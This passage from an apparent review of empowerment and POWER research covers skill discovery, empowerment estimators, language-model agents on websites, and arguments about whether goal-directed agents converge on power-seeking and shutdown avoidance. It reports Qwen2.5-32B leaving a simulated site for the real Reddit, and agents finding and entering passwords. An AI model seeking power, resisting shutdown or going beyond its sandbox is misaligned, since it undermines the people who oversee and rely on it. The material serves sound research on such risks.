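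Spending control also has different consequences in different environments. An agent that moves from K to R1 on the key graph loses its 2 bits for good. A robot that kicks a ball away loses control of the ball, but can regain it by walking after the ball. In Crafter, an agent can carry a tool and use it again. An estimate of current empowerment doesn't distinguish these cases, but an agent that expects many tasks should care whether it can recover the control it gives up.

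Resource gathering is the clearest example of accumulation. The seeking policy collects wood and saplings, which let the agent build and plant, and makes a crafting table, which lets it make tools. Each item makes more inventories reachable. No reward is defined in terms of wood or swords, but choosing to measure empowerment over the inventory makes such items much more likely to matter.

Early in training, agents also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues describe this as building a house. They show selected examples of placed objects from all five training runs, but don't report how often agents build such structures or whether those agents live longer. Placing a table uses up wood, which changes the inventory and helps the classifier identify the skill. The agents may therefore have had a reason other than shelter to place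 tables.

The evidence about survival is more informative because the classifier wasn't given the agent's health, hunger or thirst. Ji and colleagues left these out because learning to control health would include learning to lower it. The agents still learned to avoid and kill zombies and skeletons. A dead agent can't change its inventory, so staying alive helps an agent control the variables the classifier was given.

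An agent can also learn to survive from a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Ji and colleagues report that this reward produced survival skills but no complex crafting. The reward is the same whether the agent is empty-handed or has a sword and a stock of wood, while empowerment gives more value to the second situation. On the key graph, a survival reward would make a dead end as good as K, since the agent stays alive in both.

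### High estimates without useful behaviour

Ji and colleagues also changed parts of SEE one at a time and trained each variant three times. In one variant, they trained the skills and the seeking policy in separate episodes that all began at the usual starting point. The skills still made sense from that point, but the seeking policy no longer reached the blocks or the centre of the arena, and it unlocked few achievements in Craftax, which supports the two-stage design.

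Other changes separated the empowerment estimate from the quality of the behaviour:

| Variant | Estimated empowerment | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, with a more flexible classifier | higher than standard SEE | covers less of the arena |
| Ant, classifier trained only on skills run from copied states | high | seeking policy barely moves |
| Craftax, classifier trained on pairs of states from anywhere in an episode | collapses | many achievements |
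| Craftax, penalty left out throughout | no longer a valid lower bound | more than 9 achievements |
| Craftax, full penalty throughout | lower than standard SEE | far fewer achievements |

The first two variants suffer from saturation because the classifier can identify skills from tiny differences among 42 continuous variables. In the robot environments, SEE adds random noise to the states when it trains the classifier, which makes differences smaller than the noise hard to use. The noise alone evidently isn't enough, since in AntSoccer, skills trained with the more flexible classifier moved the ball through only 280 of the arena's 576 cells, compared with 539 for standard SEE, despite the same noise.

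SEE trains its classifier one way for the game and another for the robots, because neither procedure worked best everywhere. Running fresh skills from copied game states kept the estimates from collapsing in Craftax, but the same procedure made the classifier overfit in Ant. Someone applying SEE to a new environment would have to choose between the two procedures again.

The variant without the penalty unlocked the most achievements, but its value function no longer estimates a lower bound on empowerment. Some of SEE's success in Craftax may therefore come from the extra exploration early in training rather than from seeking empowerment. Ji and colleagues caution that the estimates from different variants aren't directly comparable, because their objectives differ. Even so, the results show that a high score alone isn't evidence of control. Within standard SEE, the estimate and the number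 of achievements did rise together over five training runs.

Even with a more accurate classifier, a high score wouldn't necessarily be meaningful. Ji and colleagues showed in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that a state's true empowerment can be high even when the choice of skill barely affects the agent's reward.

### Estimating control from recordings

SEE has to run skills to find out where they lead. Garg and colleagues (October 2026) estimate potential empowerment from recorded transitions alone. Each transition (s, a, s′) gives a state, the action taken there and the next state. The data include no rewards or skill labels, and the policy that produced them can be unknown.

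This is possible because the mutual information between skills and future states depends only on each skill's discounted state occupancy, and occupancies obey a recursion:

p(s₊ | s, a, z) = (1 − γ) · 1[s₊ = s] + γ · E[ p(s₊ | s′, z) ].

The first term is the chance that the random stopping time comes immediately, so that the future state is the present one. The second term covers the cases where the agent continues from s′, which comes from the recordings, and the skill policy chooses what to do next. If one recording goes from J to K and another from K to R3, a model trained on this recursion can learn that some skill leads from J to R3, even if no recording contains the whole route.

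Garg and colleagues train this model together with 50 skills. The model predicts where each skill leads, and they train the skill policy to make those predictions more distinct. A penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, because the model's training data doesn't cover very different ones. After training, they estimate the empowerment of any state by the mutual information of the skills there.

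Saturation is again a problem because, in a deterministic continuous environment, fifty skills whose paths never meet after the start would score the maximum of γ · log₂ 50, or 5.59 bits at γ = 0.99, however close together the paths were. Garg and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to every action. Each skill then reaches a range of states near its path, and skills with nearby paths overlap, so the score depends on how far apart the paths are.

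In theory, the amount of noise determines how far apart two paths must be to count as different. But when Garg and colleagues varied the noise a thousandfold in one maze, the learned estimate hardly changed. This is convenient for users, but it suggests that something else may also limit the estimate, perhaps the fixed-width Gaussian that the model uses for every skill's future.

The resulting maps look sensible. In a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at two corridor junctions and lower in dead ends. In another maze, it collapsed at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, which is correct because the agent can't choose the exit. Along recorded AntSoccer trajectories, the estimate rose as the robot approached the ball, dropped when it kicked the ball and rose again as it caught up. For a robot arm, the estimate rose as the arm grasped a block but fell while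 the arm held the block in the air, because it had to keep its gripper closed.

Garg and colleagues compared these maps with those from four adaptations of existing estimators. The DADS-based version gave estimates at its maximum almost everywhere. Another captured the broad pattern but was noisy, and the other two failed. As with SEE, true values weren't available, so the comparison relies on expectations about where empowerment should be high.

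The estimate can also reflect which behaviors were recorded. In one dataset, the robot dribbled the ball in nearly every trajectory that passed close to it. When the penalty for departing from recorded actions was too strong, all the skills dribbled near the ball, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. The map then showed low empowerment near the ball, where the robot had the most control. A weaker penalty fixed this, but the range of useful penalties spanned only about a factor of ten.

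### Using the estimate to explore

Garg and colleagues then used the estimate to help agents explore in OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks with recorded data. The agents had to reach goals in mazes, push a ball or move a cube, and they received a reward only when they reached the goal.

A direct reward for empowerment could keep an agent at a junction when its goal lies down a corridor. The bonus therefore depends on the highest empowerment anywhere along a trajectory, so the agent loses no reward by moving on. The bonus also fades to zero by halfway through training. SEE's seeking policy, by contrast, has an incentive to stay where empowerment is high until a skill takes over.

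This bonus wouldn't favour the key on the key graph. Every trajectory starts at J, which has more potential empowerment than K, so routes to the dead ends and routes through K all have the same maximum potential empowerment. The bonus can help only if the agent starts in a state that gives it less control than another state it can reach, such as the corner of a maze.

The agent with the bonus outperformed the basic agent in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and did about as well in the other four, with five training runs for each combination. The bonus also helped on several tasks when combined with a novelty bonus or with a method that uses pretrained skills. Garg and colleagues tried three bonus weights for each combination and reported the best result. The basic agent has no bonus weight to tune, so some of the smaller gains may come from choosing the best of three.

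AntSoccer, for example, showed no clear gain on either of its datasets. The map correctly highlighted the ball, which the robot had to reach before it could push it to a goal. An estimate can therefore identify a useful state without improving the agent's performance on the task that follows.

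## What discovered skills add to a planner with limited computation

Reaching a state with many options helps an agent only if it can find the actions that use them. On the key graph, K has a POWER of 4/5 because an optimal agent picks the best of the four rooms. An agent that holds the key for the first time and moves at random gets a room worth 1/2 on average, the same as a dead end. Skills can help such an agent achieve more from the same state.

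### Power over what an agent can find

Turner and colleagues describe a bounded agent with a function they call pol. It takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows for them. Suboptimal POWER is then

POWER_pol(s, γ) = E[ (1 − γ) · V(s′) ].

The average is over reward functions R and next states s′, and V(s′) is the return from s′ under the policy that pol assigns to R. If that policy is always optimal, the formula gives ordinary POWER.

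In the example from the first section, two rare endings each require one specific action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. An agent that had tried a billion actions a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, so it would have practically no chance of finding either ending.

With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the agent's suboptimal POWER at the start is 1/2 while it moves at random. It rises to 3/4 once the agent can steer to the three endings it is likely to stumble on, and would reach 5/6 if the agent could steer to all five. Turner and colleagues conclude that a bounded agent can gain power by improving pol, its mapping from reward functions to policies, as well as by moving to a better state. Skill discovery improves pol, while a seeking policy like the one in SEE moves the agent to a better state.

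The same calculation applies to the key graph. An agent at J that can reach k different end states, and picks the best of them for each reward function, has a suboptimal POWER of k/(k + 1). Any three skills with different end states give 3/4, and all seven give 7/8, which is the full POWER of J. The first few skills add the most, since going from one to three adds 0.25 and going from three to seven adds only 0.125.

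This assumes that rewards treat all end states alike. Suppose instead that the dead ends are always worth nothing and only the rooms have independent uniform rewards:

| What an agent at J can do | Suboptimal POWER, all end states rewarded | Suboptimal POWER, only rooms rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| move at random | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| reach three dead ends | 0.75 | 0 |
| reach two dead ends and a room | 0.75 | 0.50 |
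| reach a dead end and two rooms | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| reach three rooms | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| reach all seven | 0.875 | 0.80 |

Every set of three skills has the same mutual information between skill and final state, 1.58 bits, but the value of a set now ranges from 0 to 0.75. An agent that uses only its three dead-end skills does worse than one that moves at random, because random moves lead to a room a quarter of the time. If training produced skills for three random end states, the average value of a set would be 0.6. But it may well produce skills for the dead ends, which an untrained agent finds first.

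The definition also assumes that the agent knows at once which skill suits the task, but skills still help if it has to find out by trial. When R3 holds the only reward, random moves from J reach it in about one run in 16, while an agent that tries its seven skills one at a time needs at most seven runs, and four on average.

### Planning with skills as moves

Trying skills one at a time becomes wasteful when a task needs several in a row. An agent with a predictive model can compare combinations before it acts. DADS learns such a model along with its skills. Sharma and colleagues use it to plan as soon as a task arrives, without further training:

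1. Sample a batch of plans. Each plan is a short list of skill codes, and the agent will hold each code for a fixed number of steps.
2. Simulate every plan with the learned model and add up the task's reward.
3. Shift the sampling towards the codes in plans that scored well, and repeat a few times.
4. Run the first skill of the resulting plan, then plan again from the state it leads to.

The planner's horizon is the number of skills in the plan times the number of steps each skill lasts, so four skills of ten steps each reach 40 steps ahead. If the agent had ten actions and ten skills, there would be 10⁴⁰ action sequences of that length but only 10,000 skill plans. But the model still predicts one step at a time, so simulating each plan takes 40 predictions, and the errors can build up. This is a good reason to train skills to be predictable, as DADS does. Sharma and colleagues report that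 planning over skills clearly outperformed standard model-based reinforcement learning and could handle tasks with rare rewards.

Planning also lets an agent do more with a small skill set. In the ten-stage corridor from the section on optimal skill sets, an agent with two skills, always-left and always-right, couldn't collect a reward on the left at stage 3 and another on the right at stage 7. A planner that can switch skills after stage 5 collects both. To collect rewards on the left at stage 3 and on the right at stage 4, it would have to be able to switch after every stage, and so would again have to compare all 1,024 routes. How long the agent holds each skill therefore determines both how far ahead it can plan and which plans it can make.

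Designers can also stack skills in levels. In hierarchical empowerment, the skills at one level serve as the actions of the level above, where the agent searches for distinguishable outcomes further away. Suppose a first-level skill consists of five actions, and each skill at the second and third levels consists of five skills from the level below. A third-level skill then lasts 125 steps. If the agent has four actions to choose from and keeps eight skills at each of the two lower levels, an exhaustive search at all three levels examines 66,560 sequences, compared with about 10⁷⁵ for a direct search over sequences of 125 actions.

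This saving depends on the lower levels keeping the right skills. If the key is twelve steps away and no first-level skill ends along the path to it, the second level may have no skills it can combine to reach the key.

### Keeping only a few action sequences

*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017), a thesis that includes joint work with Polani and Nehaniv, examines which action sequences an agent keeps when its memory is limited. The agent moves north, south, east or west in a grid world, so it has 4,096 possible sequences of six moves. A limit of 2 bits lets it keep four of them.

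To choose which sequences to keep, the method first calculates empowerment over all 4,096 sequences. It then groups sequences with similar outcomes using the information bottleneck, a compression technique that preserves as much information as possible about a chosen variable (here, the final state). From each group it keeps a sequence that clearly belongs there and contributes a lot to empowerment.

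The agent kept sequences that ended in cells no other sequence could reach. In an open grid, only one sequence of six moves ends six cells to the north, but 20 sequences end three cells north and three cells east. Because those 20 lead to the same outcome, each contributes less. The agent therefore prefers sequences with extreme endpoints, and two of the sequences it keeps can end almost side by side.

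The selection improved with a little noise, in the form of a 5% chance that each move would be replaced by a random one. The agent then kept one sequence through each of four doors, since sequences with distant end points are harder to confuse. It also learned to waste a move pushing against a door frame. A random move in the opposite direction would then hit the other side of the frame and leave the agent in place, which cuts the chance of a disturbance on that move from 3.75% to 2.5%.

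Anthony then used the method to look further ahead. The agent examined all sequences of five moves, kept 16, extended each by another five moves, kept 16 of the results, and extended those by five more. This took 33,792 evaluations, compared with about a billion for all sequences of 15 moves. The sequences it kept reached the far ends of the grid in all four directions and more than half of the furthest corner points.

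However, Anthony found that sequences which began differently often converged later, so the agent used its small memory to store several routes to nearly the same place. The agent selects sequences by how distinctive their end points are, without considering what it could do from there. Suppose it examines single moves from J on the key graph and can keep three of the four. D1, D2, D3 and K are equally distinctive, so it may well drop K and lose all four rooms as a result.

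Anthony discusses an informal remedy called collective empowerment, which counts the states the agent could reach next from all its kept end points together. By this measure, the three dead ends score 3, while K and two dead ends score 6. Later in the thesis, Anthony groups action sequences by how much their possible futures overlap, which also accounts for the next steps.

### Does gaining power take a long plan?

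One objection in the first section was that an agent with limited computation wouldn't find the long, elaborate plans needed to gain power. Suppose the key is at the end of a ten-step path, and only one of the four actions at each step stays on the path. A planner that searches over actions has to find one sequence among about a million, and it has to search eleven moves ahead to reach a room. Once "fetch the key" is a skill, the same planner only has to search two choices ahead, fetching the key and then entering a room. With eight skills, that means comparing 64 plans.

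So a long sequence of actions doesn't require a long plan, and the objection doesn't apply to an agent that already has the skill. But the benefit must also come soon enough. If the key became useful only after twenty more choices, a planner that looked two choices ahead would have no reason to fetch it, unless it had learned from experience that holding the key is valuable.

It is harder to explain how the agent got the skill. VIM's five-step action sequences could give no credit for reaching a key ten steps away. A random stopping time has no fixed cut-off, but it gives less credit for distant outcomes because fewer runs last long enough to reach them. At γ = 0.9, 35% of runs last longer than ten steps, and at γ = 0.5 only 0.1% do. Even with a long horizon, an agent that moves at random stays on the path to the key about once in a million runs. If the discovery method's score has already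 saturated on nearer outcomes, the agent has no incentive to keep trying.

If training does produce the skill, then the search for the key took place during training. Training can use far more computation than any single decision, and the agent can reuse the skill in every later task. Limited planning at the time of acting therefore offers little reassurance about power-seeking. Limited exploration in training is a better reason to doubt that an agent will have the skill.

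An agent can also learn skills that others have already discovered. For example, a language model trained on human writing can learn how people find a password and log in to an account without discovering either step by trial and error.

### Empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much control language model agents have when they act in text-based games, on websites and through software tools. The measure is the mutual information between a single action and the state at a random later time, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits.

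This is a form of effective empowerment without a skill code, and omitting the code can change how states rank. Suppose an agent on the key graph is given one of the seven end states at random as its goal and always reaches it. For γ close to 1, its move from J carries 1.66 bits about the final state, and its move from K carries 2 bits. K therefore ranks above J, whereas potential empowerment ranks J above K. The ranking reverses because a single action at J only partly determines the final state.

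An agent that always takes the same action in a given state would score zero, however capable it was. Song and colleagues therefore gave the models many different goals so that their behaviour would vary, although the estimator never receives the goals or rewards.

Text makes the estimation difficult because many sentences can describe the same state. A method that counts states would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different places. The estimator, EELMA, turns each text into a short list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. It then learns two scores for how well a later observation fits, one based on the current observation alone and one based on both that observation and the action. The difference between the scores estimates how much information the action gives about the later observation.

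Each score comes from a valid lower bound, but the difference between the scores is not a lower bound, so EELMA can overstate control as well as understate it. Song and colleagues tested it in a small grid world and in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, because they could compute the true values directly in both. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with those values. When the text was paraphrased, EELMA's errors for individual states stayed much smaller than those of counting, but in one comparison its average for Tower of Hanoi fell from 0.22 to 0.03 bits, while the true value was about 0.30.

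The most relevant result for planners with limited computation comes from Song and colleagues, who removed the instruction to reason before acting. Estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi, and performance fell too. The environment was the same, so the difference came from the policies that the model could find. Making the games harder also widened the gap between the control the models achieved and the maximum the game allowed.

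On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, Song and colleagues compared four models. Estimated empowerment rose with task reward on three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. It was unrelated to reward on the shopping site, where tasks required reasoning about prices and the models could already navigate easily. With all sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, but measures of behavioural variety correlated even less with reward (−0.04 to 0.16).

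An agent can have high empowerment and still fail at its tasks, as happened in two cases. Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated copy of Reddit in about 40% of its runs, often for the real website. It reached many different pages, which raised its empowerment, but it didn't complete its tasks. In a retail customer-service test where every model failed more than 90% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment scores because they made up invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. In an airline version of the test, where success rates were higher, empowerment ranked the three models correctly.

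Song and colleagues also built a close analogue of the key by removing the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did this in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and entering invalid ones scored −0.09, even though logging in itself earned no reward.

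True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure must be off by about 0.1 bits, which is large next to the effect. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The agent's instructions also gave it the address of the password page and set tasks that required logging in. The experiment suggests that an observer could use empowerment to spot when an agent gains access, but it doesn't test whether an agent would seek access that its task didn't call for.

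### How far goals converge on power

Some writers on AI alignment go further than the POWER theorems and argue that the best long-term plans for almost any goal begin by gathering knowledge, resources and influence. If they are right, empowerment could serve as a proxy for nearly every long-term goal, and it would be a better proxy for more patient agents.

The key graph supports only part of this. With independent uniform rewards, patience raises the share of goals for which the key is the best choice from 1/4 to 4/7. A dead end is best for the other 3/7 however patient the agent is, and the key would have to open 27 rooms to be best for 90% of goals. An agent with the key must also give up all its empowerment to enter a room. Entering a room settles the agent's entire future, so this case isn't answered by the defenders' reply that agents give up control mostly for short-term wants, which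 a designer could handle separately. The claim fits Crafter better because tools there are reusable.

Tarsney asks what one can predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. Each option gives the agent a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, to choose from. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger option. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Free information and free extra skills are valuable for a similar reason, since an agent can always ignore them.

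But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also compares sets after relabelling their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, which ranks more pairs of options but not all of them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power correctly predicts which option agents are more likely to choose if we know only that their goals don't favour any outcome in advance.

The proof compares the power to avoid an outcome with the power to promote one. When there are four possible outcomes, an agent with the first power can rule out any one of them, and each of the others then has probability 1/3. An agent with the second power can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has probability 1/6.

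| | Rule out one outcome | Promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| expected utility if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

Empowerment is higher for the option that avoids the one bad outcome, whatever the agent wants. That option suits an agent that is easy to please, but an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so empowerment would mispredict its choice. POWER can depend on the distribution of goals, but then one has to know something about that distribution.

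Tarsney thinks the convergence argument has more predictive value when it concerns absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. So the argument better predicts the behavior of an agent with a good chance of dominating its world than that of one among many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

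Thorstad focuses on the step from "power is useful" to "agents will pursue it to a catastrophic degree". Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. An agent could also keep its options open in order to help people.

Thorstad's second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, replacing D1 on the key graph with 100 states in which the agent only counts sheep would make entering Dreamland optimal for 100 out of 106 goals, or 94%. If this correctly predicts what agents would do, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If the prediction fails because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting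 states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to shutdown as well.

The second answer seems right. As with the action log, we can base a prediction on a count of options only if agents are likely to care how the options differ.

The last objection is to how the theorems count reassignments of reward. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those two values gives another possible set of preferences, but not one Thorstad could easily have had. Likewise, we can infer little about an agent from the number of power-seeking reward functions unless its training could easily have produced them.

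Training can lead an agent to treat a useful step as a goal. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that GPT-4o, when asked, rejected this strategy and also refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. Those answers show that the model understands the objections, but they are weaker evidence about what an agent does during a long task. However, Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic power-seeking, which doesn't require showing that future agents will be safe.

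### Control over states and control over others

Empowerment and POWER, as defined so far, don't account for other agents. Tarsney points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power becomes at least partly rivalrous. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others.

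To illustrate the difference, suppose two agents start at J on the key graph, there is only one key, and any number of agents can share a dead end. If the first agent takes the key, the second can reach only the three dead ends, and its POWER falls from 7/8 to 3/4. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the first agent takes the key for 4/7 of its possible goals, none of which concern the second agent. If the agents could copy the key and share the rooms, the first would gain just as much and the second would lose nothing.
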